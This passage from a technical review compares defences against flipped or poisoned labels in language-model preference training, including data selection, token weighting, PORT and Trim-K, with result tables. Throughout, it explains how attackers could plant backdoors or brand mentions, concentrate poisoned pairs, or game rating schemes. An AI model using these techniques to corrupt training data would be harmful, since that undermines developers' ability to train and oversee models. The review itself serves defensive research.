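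| Pairs used | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward model, highest margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model, margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model, most negative margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Small DPO model, highest margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Small DPO model, most negative margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
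| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Whole dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on the pairs with the most negative margins gave much worse results than training on random pairs, as one would expect if many of those labels were wrong. But the training loss fell as fast on these pairs as on the pairs with the highest margins. Therefore, neither fast learning nor a large absolute margin shows that a label is right.

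Each judge also failed on one dataset. The reward model's top-ranked pairs were slightly worse than random pairs on Anthropic's dialogue data, and the small DPO model's top-ranked pairs were much worse than random on the summaries. BeeS did well on all three datasets.

Selecting a small dataset may also concentrate poison. Suppose 600 of 60,000 pairs are poisoned and a developer keeps 6,000. If all the poisoned pairs are kept, their share of the training data rises from 1% to 10%. This could happen with planted responses like those of Baumgärtner and colleagues, because an uncompromised judge might give them high margins.

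### What small-margin pairs contribute

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that discarding pairs with similar ratings wastes information. Its method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, starting with the largest differences. It then trains the model to imitate the chosen responses in the remaining pairs, about 7,400 from UltraFeedback. With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for plain DPO. But on Arena-Hard, another test of instruction following, it scored 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for DPO.

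The benefit depended on imitating only a few pairs. The AlpacaEval result fell to 6.5% when the threshold was raised to 1 and to 3.8% at 1.5, both below plain DPO.

Flipping a pair with a small margin usually does little harm under this method, because the model imitates a response that is almost as good. An experiment on image segmentation suggests that such flips can also be tolerable in preference training. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (2026) reversed every preference with a margin below 0.15, and the average score was still 42.4, compared with 35.3 before adaptation.

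Planted content is a greater concern because MixDPO would train the model to imitate a response with a planted mention if that response is about as good as the other one in the pair. Imitation directly raises the response's absolute probability, which DPO does not necessarily do. This might make it easier to plant a mention, although Pang and colleagues did not test an attack.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, also found small margins useful, provided that both responses are good. They trained Llama 3 8B with SimPO on a third of UltraFeedback. Training on responses with high average scores and little variation gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 25.2%, compared with 17.5% for the whole dataset and 4.2% for the responses with the most variation. Selecting for low variation without requiring high scores gave at most 8.6%.

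This seems to contradict Deng and colleagues, who got better results from large margins. Part of the difference may be that Lee and colleagues ignore the sign when they measure variation, so their high-variation group can mix clearly correct labels with clearly wrong ones. They did find more disagreement between labels and scores in that group than among the high-quality, low-variation responses.

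The best training pairs also depend on the model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked 5,000 training pairs by how well their gradients matched those of a validation set. In models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, training on the lowest third worsened performance on other pairs, the highest third eventually led to overfitting, and the middle third gave steady improvement. Some pairs helped one model and harmed another, so a selection made for one model may not suit its successor.

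### Where the margin comes from

Signed margins from a judge that the attacker cannot influence give the best protection, because they reveal a flipped label whenever the judge ranks the two responses correctly. *MAPES* (2026) applies a simple filter of this kind to UltraFeedback, removing pairs whose chosen response scores lower than the rejected one.

Such a filter can help even if it often makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs are flipped and the judge ranks 90% of all pairs correctly. Removing pairs with negative margins would eliminate 90 flipped pairs and 990 clean ones, reducing the flipped share from 1% to about 0.1%. But an attacker who knew the judge's scores could flip only the pairs it ranks wrongly, and all of those would pass. A judge may also do poorly on unfamiliar data, as the reward model did on Anthropic's dialogues. On poisoned image data, the reward-gap detector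 in *The Alignment Illusion* did no better than chance.

The filter also needs scores that are separate from the labels. In many datasets, including UltraFeedback, the response with the higher score becomes the chosen one. An attacker who changes the scores before this step changes the label too, so the margin stays positive.

An absolute margin cannot reveal a flipped label because it stays the same when the label is flipped. Lee and colleagues measure variation in scores, which for two responses is the square of half the score difference and so is also the same for either label. They therefore check labels separately by comparing them with the scores. *P²-DPO* (2026) uses a signed margin from the reference model but keeps only the central 95% of pairs. If the margins are symmetric around zero, this filter would also treat a pair and its flipped version alike.

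A reward model trained on the poisoned pairs can learn their errors, as Rando and Tramèr's did on triggered prompts. Selecting data by that model's margins would favour the poisoned pairs and remove clean ones that contradicted them. This is an inference, since their experiment did not use the reward model to select data.

Training the judge on a small random sample doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example, a sample of 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs would contain about 40 on the poisoned topic, 32 of them flipped. The small DPO model in BeeS could learn the reversed preference from these. It would then give low margins to the honest pairs, while a clean reward model would give low margins to the flipped ones. BeeS might then remove most pairs on the topic, and the model trained on the remaining data would keep whatever preference it had before training. Several judges trained on the same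 data would add little protection. The combination formula assumes that the sources make independent errors, but Deng and colleagues found that the margins of small DPO models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated.

Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer the chosen response, as they did for the reward models of Llama 2. This lets a malicious annotator set the weight or target of their own flipped pairs. Suppose annotators rate strength from 1 to 3, and the attacker gives a 3 while everyone else gives a 1. The table shows how this changes the flipped pair's calculated poison share in the 100-pair example, with every clean pair at a margin of 3.

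| Use of the rating | State of the flipped pair | Attacker reports 1 | Attacker reports 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | Contradicted, margin −3 | 17% | 38% |
| Target | Contradicted, margin −3 | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Multiplier | Fitted, margin 3 | 1% | 2.9% |
| Target | Fitted, margin 3 | 1% | 4.1% |

An attacker gains most from exaggerating the strength of a preference when the rating multiplies the loss and the model still favors the response that the flipped label rejects. A developer could rescale the ratings so that every annotator has the same average, but an attacker could offset this by reporting weak preferences on the pairs they label honestly. It would be safer to have someone else rate the strength of each preference, without seeing which response the first annotator chose.

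## Token weights

The weights covered so far apply to a whole pair, whereas token weights make some tokens count more than others. An attacker may care about only a few tokens in a response, such as a company's name or the opening words that determine whether the model refuses. Token weights have done well in tests with random flips, but there seems to be no published test of them on deliberately poisoned preference pairs.

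### Splitting the margin into tokens

The implicit margin is a sum over tokens, as noted earlier. With s_t for the log-ratio of one token, log(π/π_ref), it is

m = β · [Σ s_t over the chosen response − Σ s_t over the rejected response].

Token-weighted versions of DPO multiply each s_t by a weight w_t before adding, which gives a weighted margin m_w, and train on −log σ(m_w). If training treats the weights as constants, the gradient of the loss is

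−β · σ(−m_w) · [Σ w_t ∇ log π(token) over the chosen response − the same sum over the rejected response].

The token weights therefore change the margin, which changes the gradient coefficient of the whole pair, and they also set each token's share of the pair's gradient.

Multiplying every weight by the same number is equivalent to multiplying β by it. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) normally use weights that average 1 within each response. They also tested weights that sum to 1, which divides the average weight by the response length, about 360 tokens on average. To compensate, they raised β from 0.005 to 2, a factor of 400.

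### When five tokens hold half the weight

Suppose a response has 200 tokens with an average weight of 1, and five of them account for half the total weight. Each of the five has a weight of 20, and each of the other 195 has a weight of 0.51. The five tokens' share of the response's influence on training rises from 2.5% under equal weights to 50%.

This doesn't mean the heavy tokens end up moving 20 times as far, because their weights also enter the margin. The pair reaches a large margin after those tokens have moved only a little, and its gradient then nearly vanishes. The table shows this for a simple case with β = 0.1, where only the chosen response changes and each token's log-probability moves independently, in proportion to its weight.

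| Token | Initial pull, relative to plain DPO | Rise in log-probability when the margin reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any token under plain DPO | 1 | 0.15 |
| One of the five heavy tokens | 20 | 0.29 |
| One of the other 195 tokens | 0.51 | 0.0075 |

Whether concentrated weights help an attacker depends on where the poison is and how long training lasts. If the five heavy tokens are a planted company name, the model learns the name much faster at first but ends up raising its probability only about twice as far. If the poison is a slant spread across the other 195 tokens, these move half as fast at first and only a twentieth as far by the time the margin reaches 3, so concentration would weaken that attack. In a real model, the differences would be smaller because tokens share parameters, and raising the probability of one also changes others.

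Concentrating the token weights also lengthens a pair's gradient. If the gradients of the 200 tokens are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the weights in the example make their sum 3.2 times as long as equal weights would. If this happens only to the flipped pair in the 100-pair example, and all weighted margins stay at 3 or −3, that pair's share of the summed gradient lengths rises from 17% to 39%, even though its average token weight is the same as every other pair's.

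### Weights from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate how good each token is by comparing two models, π⁺, which leans towards good responses, and π⁻, which leans towards bad ones. The weight is

w_t = exp(μ · clamp(log(π⁺/π⁻), L, U)),

where μ is 1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The clamp is a form of weight clipping that keeps the log-ratio between L and U. With the default limits of −0.5 and 1.5, weights range from 0.61 to 4.5 in the chosen response and from 0.22 to 1.6 in the rejected one, so no token can count more than 7.4 times as much as another in the same response.

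The limits determine how concentrated the weights can become. The table's third column gives the largest share of the weight that five of 200 tokens could hold, and the last column gives the win rate that Liu and colleagues measured against plain DPO.

| Limits | Largest ratio between two weights | Largest share for five tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 7.4 | 16% | 79.3% |
| −1 to 2 | 20 | 34% | 78.7% |
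| −2 to 4 | 403 | 91% | 78.4% |
| −4 to 8 | 163,000 | Almost 100% | 69.4% |

On clean data, the method works about equally well with the first three settings, so a developer worried about planted words could use the tightest limits with no apparent loss in performance.

There are three ways to obtain the two models. The first variant gives a single model opposite instructions, such as to be harmless or harmful. The second fine-tunes one model on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. The third trains one model with DPO on the original pairs and another with the labels swapped. On Llama 2 7B, a safety classifier rated 74.4% of responses safe after plain DPO, and 75.9%, 89.6% and 96.7% after the three variants. The third needs about three times as much computation as one epoch of plain DPO, but three epochs of plain DPO reached only 79.8%.

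Liu and colleagues also swapped 20% of the labels at random. The share of safe responses fell by 9.2 points under plain DPO, 4.9 under the second variant and 3.5 under the third. They attribute the smaller drops to the method's ability to discount bad tokens in good responses. A simpler explanation is that the weights discount the whole flipped pair. If the two models have learned the majority preference, a token with a log-ratio of 1.5 in the better response has a weight of 4.5 when that response is labelled chosen, but only 0.22 when it is labelled rejected.

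This protection could backfire in a backdoor attack. The second and third variants train their weighting models on the same pairs as the final model. On prompts with the trigger, π⁺ could learn to favour the attacker's response, whose tokens would then receive weights of up to 4.5. The first variant avoids this because it doesn't learn from the pairs, but it hardly improved on plain DPO. An attacker who writes responses might also benefit from planting content near the end of long responses, where the estimated weights tend to be higher.

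Bad weights can make a model much less safe. With random weights, only 21% of responses were safe, compared with 74.9% with equal weights. But Liu and colleagues drew the random weights from between −0.5 and 1.5. If the draws were uniform, about a quarter of the weights were negative, which reversed the direction of training on those tokens. The result therefore tells us little about the effect of positive weights that are merely inaccurate.

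### Weights from the model's own attention

AttentionPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, needs no additional trained model. It prompts the reference model with both responses to judge which is better. A token's weight is the last-layer attention from the model's one-token verdict to that token, averaged over both orders of presentation. The method resets the first token's weight to the average because language models tend to attend heavily to initial tokens regardless of their content.

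The prompt hides the preference label, so an attacker who only flips labels can't change the weights, and a defender can't detect the flips from the weights. An attacker who writes responses and has a copy of the reference model could test which wording receives the most attention.

These weights are much more concentrated than the default limits of TIS-DPO allow. For the fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, responses averaged 269 tokens, and the heaviest token in a chosen response held 12% of the total weight on average, roughly 33 times the average token's share. Many of the heaviest tokens were words of judgement such as "True", "No" and "Yes". In the instruction-tuned version, negations such as "doesn't" also ranked highly. Such words can determine whether a response agrees or refuses, so the weights may well emphasize the part of a response that an attacker wants to change.

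AttentionPO improved some results on clean data. With the instruction-tuned model, it had a length-controlled win rate of 60.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 49.0% for DPO, but scored slightly lower than DPO on Arena-Hard. Huang and colleagues report no results with flipped labels.

### PORT

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, designed their token weights specifically for wrong labels. Let η be the probability that a pair's label is flipped, and let δ_t be the log-ratio of the chosen token at position t minus that of the rejected token at the same position. Flips shift the average gradient by a bias

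B = average of η · (gradient with the label swapped − gradient with the correct label).

For DPO, the difference in brackets is β Σ ∇δ_t, the constant shift from a flip described earlier. Weighting the tokens can shrink this bias, but it also distorts the gradient of the clean data. Zhu and colleagues bound the two errors separately:

- error from flips ≤ βK · average of (η · w_t · ‖∇δ_t‖)
- distortion of the clean gradient ≤ C · √(2 D_KL(p_w ‖ p)).

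K and C are constants, p is the distribution of the data, and p_w is the same distribution after weighting. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL grows as the weights become less equal. Minimizing the average in the first bound plus 1/λ times the divergence gives

w_t ∝ exp(−λ · η · ‖∇δ_t‖).

A token gets less weight if its label is more likely to be wrong or its gradient is longer. In principle, this covers targeted flips, because η, the probability that a label is wrong, can be 1 for the pairs an attacker picks and 0 for the rest. But a developer who knew which pairs those were could remove them instead.

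Since η is unknown and computing gradient lengths for every token is expensive, PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability that the model gives them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap at each position is the rank of the rejected token minus that of the chosen token. A large positive gap suggests a wrong label, because the model finds the rejected token much more likely. The weight is

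w_t = γ · exp(−ρ · gap), with γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3.

The paper's main definition includes the minus sign, so with a positive ρ the formula gives the most suspicious tokens the least weight, consistent with the theorem. In one place, the paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reverse this weighting and contradict the theorem.

The analysis and the practical formula agree less well in other respects. The analysis assumes that swapping the two responses leaves the weight unchanged, but in the practical formula the swap reverses the gap. Across 8,752 tokens, the gap correlated at 0.45 with the gradient length multiplied by an estimated flip probability, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that product. The gap also compares tokens at the same position, which may be unrelated once the two responses diverge.

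For uniform random flips, the guarantee that weighting reduces the bias also holds only when the flip rate exceeds the average gradient coefficient on clean pairs. If all clean pairs have the same margin, that margin must be above 0.85 at a 30% flip rate and above 4.6 at 1%. With few wrong labels, the guarantee therefore applies only late in training, when the model may already have learned a backdoor.

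### How much PORT discounts a flipped pair

The gap is always between −1 and 1, so PORT's weights range from 1.11 to 2.02. The heaviest token counts at most 1.8 times as much as the lightest, and five tokens out of 200 hold at most 4.5% of the weight. PORT is therefore unlikely to greatly amplify a planted phrase, but it cannot suppress one much either. If the planted tokens are very unlikely and the tokens they compete with are very likely, their weight falls by 26% relative to a gap of zero, then rises again as the model learns them.

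The effect on ordinary flips is also mild. Using a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues measured average rank differences in 128 pairs. The half with the larger differences averaged 0.37. If every token had this difference, a correctly labelled pair would have a weight of 1.67 and a flipped pair 1.34. In the 100-pair example, with the weighted margin of the clean pairs at 3, these weights lower the flipped pair's share from 17% to about 14%, while Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 lowers it to 1%.

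### PORT's results with random errors

Zhu and colleagues compared PORT with other methods on Anthropic's harmlessness data, with labels flipped at random. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 100 prompts with those of the model before preference training. The table shows the win rates. SamS chooses which pairs in each batch to train on, and β-DPO adjusts β during training.

| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
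|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.3% | 56.8% | 53.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 65.1% | 63.5% | 61.8% |
| SamS | 65.9% | 65.8% | 60.1% |
| β-DPO | 66.7% | 64.3% | 60.9% |
| PORT | 68.5% | 67.6% | 65.9% |

As the share of flipped preference pairs rose from 20% to 40%, PORT lost 2.6 points, Dr. DPO 3.3 and plain DPO 5.9. The share of responses that a classifier judged safe fell from 56% to 53% under PORT and from 45% to 38% under DPO. The safety test used only 100 prompts, so the 5-point gap between PORT and Dr. DPO at 40% flips amounts to five responses. The measure also counts evasive answers as safe. In the paper's example of a safe PORT answer, the model responds to a request for help harming a relative with a rambling account of Mother's Day.

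In AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, 30% of the labels were flipped. With Llama 2 7B, PORT won 67.6% of comparisons, SamS 64.8%, β-DPO 63.2% and DPO 56.8%. With Qwen3 4B, SamS won 53.8%, PORT 53.6% and DPO 46.3%. PORT had the highest reward-model score with both models.

Zhu and colleagues tested a second kind of error, ambiguity, in which labels are more likely to be wrong when the two responses are close in quality. On the harmlessness data, at their 40% noise level, PORT won 62.5% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 58.5% and DPO 53.5%.

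It is hard to tell how much of PORT's advantage comes from treating tokens differently. Because γ is 1.5, PORT acts roughly like DPO with β = 0.15, while the other DPO-based methods used β = 0.1. On a validation set, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 more than tripled the model's average margin towards the better response, whereas changing ρ between 0.1 and 0.5 made much less difference. A comparison with DPO at β = 0.15 would help separate the effect of treating tokens differently from that of a larger β. Zhu and colleagues also report results only with added flips, so part of PORT's lead may come from better training in general.

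### Evidence from poisoned fine-tuning

The closest tests against deliberate poisoning come from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference pairs. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. The loss and gradients were largest on the first few tokens, where the model would normally begin a refusal. After six training steps, the model answered 87.9% of harmful prompts, up from 1.5%.

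Qi and colleagues' defence multiplies each token's gradient by 2σ(−b_t · rise), where the rise is the increase in the token's log-probability since fine-tuning began. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. They set b_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token's log-probability has risen by 3, its weight is 0.005 if it is the second token and 0.85 if it is the tenth.

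| Attack and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With token weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, Llama 2 7B | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmful examples, Gemma 7B | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Backdoor, Llama 2 7B | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Backdoor, Gemma 7B | 82.3% | 1.9% |

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, measured with the trigger present for backdoor attacks. Performance on ordinary tasks dropped only slightly, except that Llama's accuracy on school mathematics after fine-tuning fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

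*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses which tokens to protect by comparing a safety-trained model's probabilities with its base model's, rather than by their position. When up to 10% of the data was harmful, attacks on models of 1 to 9 billion parameters succeeded on 6% to 9% of prompts in one benchmark and 14% to 30% in another.

These results show that limiting a few well-chosen tokens can stop some attacks. But both defences start with a model that already refuses harmful requests and protect that behaviour from change. Developers often use preference training to teach refusals, and the same limits would slow that learning.

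### What a test on preference pairs would need

A test of token weights could start from the comparison of random and margin-based flips in *TPO*, which keeps the validation and test data clean and gives each robust loss a similar tuning budget. But those experiments measure average preference accuracy, which a backdoor or a planted name would hardly change. The test would also have to measure how often the attack succeeds, with and without the trigger, and how well the model performs on clean prompts.

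Two controls would show whether the choice of tokens matters. One is plain DPO with β adjusted to match the average token weight. The other shuffles the weights among the tokens of each response, which keeps the weight equally concentrated but removes any information about which tokens are important.

The test should also record what share of the weight falls on the tokens that carry the poison throughout training, since concentrated weights can speed up an attack early and limit it later. For methods like TIS-DPO, it would need to compare weighting models trained on clean data with ones trained on the poisoned pairs. The hardest case would be an attacker who knows the scheme and writes responses whose planted tokens receive the most weight.

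## Trimming by flip impact, and how the schemes compare under attack

Yang and colleagues designed two defences for DPO, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K, against deliberately chosen flips and compared them with older robust losses on the same flipped data. No scheme did best under every kind of flip, and the loss that handled random flips best did worst under targeted ones.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

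Both defences rank pairs by flip impact. In a log-linear policy, flip impact does not depend on the labels or the stage of training. The developer has to supply K, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, but does not need clean labels or knowledge of the attacker's target.

Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the highest flip impact and trains plain DPO on the rest. It deletes these pairs whether or not their labels are wrong, so it also removes many clean pairs. An attacker who knows the rule cannot change the ranking by flipping labels, and so can only flip lower-ranked pairs, each of which does less harm.

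Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the weights of the top K. The pair with rank r among them gets the weight

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ),

and all lower-ranked pairs keep a weight of 1. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The pair with the highest impact then had a weight of 0.09, a pair halfway to the cut-off had 0.30, and a pair at the cut-off had almost 1. Together, the top 48,000 pairs kept about 38% of their original weight. A smaller τ brings the method closer to Trim-K, and a larger one brings it closer to plain DPO.

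### Clean bias and surviving attack

The guarantee for these methods concerns the gap between two average gradients, one from the defended training on attacked data and one from plain DPO on the full clean dataset. Yang and colleagues split this gap into two parts:

- The clean bias is the error that the defence would introduce even if every label were correct, because the trimmed data have a different average gradient.
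- The surviving attack is the shift caused by flipped pairs that remain in the data.

Let s₁ be the largest flip impact in the dataset, s₂ the next largest, and so on. After trimming, no remaining pair has an impact above s_(K+1). At most K flips can survive among the N − K remaining pairs, so they shift the average gradient by at most

K · s_(K+1) / (N − K).

This limit holds for every set of up to K flips, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the defence. The paper also proves that the clean bias is at most

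[K · s_(K+1) + s₁ + … + s_K] / N.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and K is 100. The 100 highest impacts average 1.5, and the next one is 1. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average gradient by at most 150/10,000, or 0.015. Trimming reduces the surviving attack to at most 100/9,900, or about 0.010, but the limit on the clean bias is 0.025. The guaranteed total is therefore 0.035, which is worse than the 0.015 limit without a defence. Trim-K has the worse limit on any dataset, because one of the terms in its limit is the whole limit for undefended DPO, (s₁ + … + s_K)/N.

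Trimming can still help, because the limit on the clean bias is very conservative. It assumes that every clean pair has a gradient coefficient of 1 and that the gradients add up in the worst way. If the clean pairs in the example had margins of 3, their coefficients would be 0.047 and the clean bias would be at most about 0.001. The total would then be about 0.011, below the 0.015 for undefended DPO. Whether trimming helps depends on how much the model still has to learn from the pairs that trimming removes.

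Yang and colleagues convert a gradient error into a parameter error by dividing by μ, the smallest curvature of the trimmed loss in the region where training happens. They show that without some minimum curvature, a constant gradient error could push the parameters further off with every step. Trimming may reduce μ, since pairs with long feature differences contribute the most curvature.

The regularized versions of both methods therefore add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the reference model's parameters. If the gradient error is at most Δ and training stays within a distance R of the reference model, the final parameters lie within

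(Δ + λR) / (μ + λ)

of those trained on clean data. This is a weighted average of R and Δ/μ, the limit without the penalty. The penalty therefore improves the guarantee only if Δ/μ is larger than R, and even an extremely strong penalty cannot bring the limit below R. But a model that had never left the reference model would also be within R of the clean-trained one. For strong penalties, the guarantee approaches what a developer could get by not training at all.

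### Weighting by uncertainty

Di, He and Gu (2024) develop a related defence for online learning in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. In each round, their algorithm sees a context, such as a prompt, picks two actions and learns which one a judge prefers. The attacker sees both actions and the true preference before deciding whether to flip the label, and can flip up to C labels in T rounds. The reward is a weighted sum of d features.

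The algorithm estimates the reward parameters θ by solving

λθ + Σ wᵢ · [σ(φᵢ · θ) − oᵢ] · φᵢ = 0,

where φᵢ is the feature difference between the two actions in round i, and oᵢ is 1 if the label favours the first action and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is smaller when the algorithm is more uncertain about the comparison. This happens when earlier comparisons reveal little about the direction of φᵢ, so few other labels would counteract a flipped one. Flip impact ignores direction. A pair whose long feature difference resembles those of thousands of other pairs has a high flip impact, even though the other pairs can largely outvote it.

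The theory measures performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Di and colleagues prove that the regret grows no faster than

d√T/κ + dC/κ,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. The flips therefore add a cost proportional to their number, and this cost does not grow with the number of rounds. Without the weights, the cost can be much higher. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that a standard unweighted method can suffer regret of order C√T on some problems. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so the weights offer a clear advantage when d/κ is well below 100.

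Large reward differences weaken this guarantee. If they can reach 5, κ is 0.0066 and each flip can raise the limit by about 150 times d. A refined version of the algorithm removes κ from the first term of the limit but not from the term for the flips.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies uncertainty weights to online RLHF that aims to improve the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. The term for flips in its bound is proportional to dC/(κα), so it is ten times as large when the method focuses on the worst 10% of cases as when it averages over all of them. Under four kinds of attack, the weighted method had lower regret than the same method without weights.

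These algorithms choose which comparisons to request, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset. A developer could still calculate similar weights for DPO from the features of all the pairs, but Yang and colleagues do not include such a method in their comparison of defences.

### One dataset, three kinds of flip

Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. A small frozen language model turned each prompt and response into 384 numbers, so training adjusted only 384 parameters. In the attacked versions, 48,000 labels (30%) were wrong, which the researchers describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

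The experiments used three ways of choosing which pairs to flip. The random attack flipped pairs at random. The top-impact attack flipped the 48,000 pairs with the highest flip impact. The targeted attack used BMP-A, the gradient-matching method from the earlier paper by Yang and colleagues. Its target was a policy as far from the reference model as the clean-trained policy, but in the opposite direction.

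The table shows the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy that plain DPO learned from clean labels and the policy each method learned, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower is better, and zero means the policies are identical. The divergence does not measure how good the responses are.

| Method | No flips | Random | Top-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
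| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularized DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Regularized Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Regularized Soft-Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

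The first column makes Trim-K, Soft-Trim-K and rDPO look better than it should, because the researchers set K and rDPO's assumed flip rate to zero there, which turns all three methods into plain DPO. If a developer wrongly expected 48,000 flips in the clean data, the distance would be 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K. In the other columns, the researchers gave rDPO the true flip rate of 30%.

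### Why the order changes

rDPO's correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. This is true of random flips, and rDPO cut the distance to a quarter of plain DPO's. In the other two attacks, the flips were concentrated on certain pairs. Suppose they raise the support for a worse response from 40% to 60% of the labels on similar pairs. Plain DPO learns a 60% preference for it, but rDPO treats this as a preference weakened by 30% random flips and "restores" it to 75%. If the support reaches 70%, rDPO's margin grows without limit.

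Dr. DPO, at the setting used here (β′ = 1), also strengthens whatever majority is in the data. Under the targeted attack, the parameters learned by rDPO and Dr. DPO ended 54 to 58 away from the clean-trained ones, farther than the attacker's target, which was 40.3 away. Plain DPO's ended 30.7 away.

It is less clear why Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO under random flips. Fujisawa and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in language models, although they judged answer quality instead of distance from a clean-trained policy. Yang and colleagues point out that Dr. DPO also discounts clean pairs that are hard to fit, but this alone doesn't explain why its distance from that policy was almost zero without flips.

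Trim-K's best result came under the top-impact attack, where attacker and defender used the same ranking, so trimming removed all 48,000 flipped pairs and no clean ones. The remaining distance of 0.018 is entirely clean bias, since trimming the same pairs from clean data gives the same result. Under random flips, the ranking doesn't help identify which labels are wrong, and Trim-K's small advantage over DPO was no larger than the variation between runs.

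Under the targeted attack, Trim-K did slightly worse than no defence. Only 42% of the flipped pairs were among the 48,000 it removed. Even this overstates how well the ranking matched the attack, because 35,256 pairs in the dataset had a flip impact of zero, and a random choice among the pairs that could affect training would have caught 38% of the flips. The embedding model read at most 256 tokens, so some prompts probably left no room for the responses, which made the two responses look identical.

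Trimming therefore removed 20,232 flipped pairs and 27,768 clean ones. Among the pairs with some impact, the flipped share fell only from 38% to 36%. The clean pairs that Trim-K removed had some of the longest feature differences, so the remaining data probably constrained the parameters less. The remaining flipped pairs would then move the model further, which could explain why trimming made things slightly worse.

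### Resistance to poison or restrained training

KLDPO and WDPO had the lowest distances under the targeted attack, but their distances were already 0.089 and 0.096 without any flips. The attack added only 0.018 and 0.007. Such small increases could mean that a method resists poisoned labels or that it learns little from any labels.

The second explanation is more likely for KLDPO, because at the τ used here KLDPO reduces an honest 80% preference to about 52%. A model that learns such weak preferences stays near the reference model whatever the labels are. WDPO's penalty also pulls the model's parameters towards those of the reference model.

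Plain regularization, which uses neither trimming nor example weights, reduced the distance under the targeted attack from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding trimming reduced it further, to 0.118. Most of regularized Trim-K's protection in this test therefore came from the regularization penalty.

The parameter distances give stronger evidence. The attacker's target was the mirror image of the clean-trained parameters, 40.3 away from them, so the reference model must have been half as far away, at about 20.2. Regularized Trim-K ended 21.2 from the clean-trained parameters and regularized Soft-Trim-K ended 21.5 from them. By this measure, the reference model, which had no preference training, was slightly closer than either. The divergence between policies might rank them differently, and adding the reference model to the table would show whether it does.

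Trimming by flip impact had some effect beyond that of regularization. Compared with regularized DPO, regularized Trim-K reduced the divergence by 26% under the top-impact attack and by 9% under the targeted one. Yang and colleagues also tested removing the same number of pairs at random from those with some flip impact. Ranking by impact did better than random trimming in all ten trials under both attacks, by 0.028 and 0.009. Random trimming did better on clean data and under random flips, by 0.009 and 0.004, because it discarded less useful information.

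### Smaller attacks

The 30% attack poisons a much larger share of the pairs than the backdoor attacks described earlier, most of which poisoned 5% or fewer. Yang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks of 5% to 30% on three datasets, each with 6,000 training pairs. The table again gives the divergence from the clean-trained policy, but computed over only two responses per prompt, so its numbers can't be compared with the ones above.

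| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | Regularized DPO | Regularized Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| | 10% | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| | 20% | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
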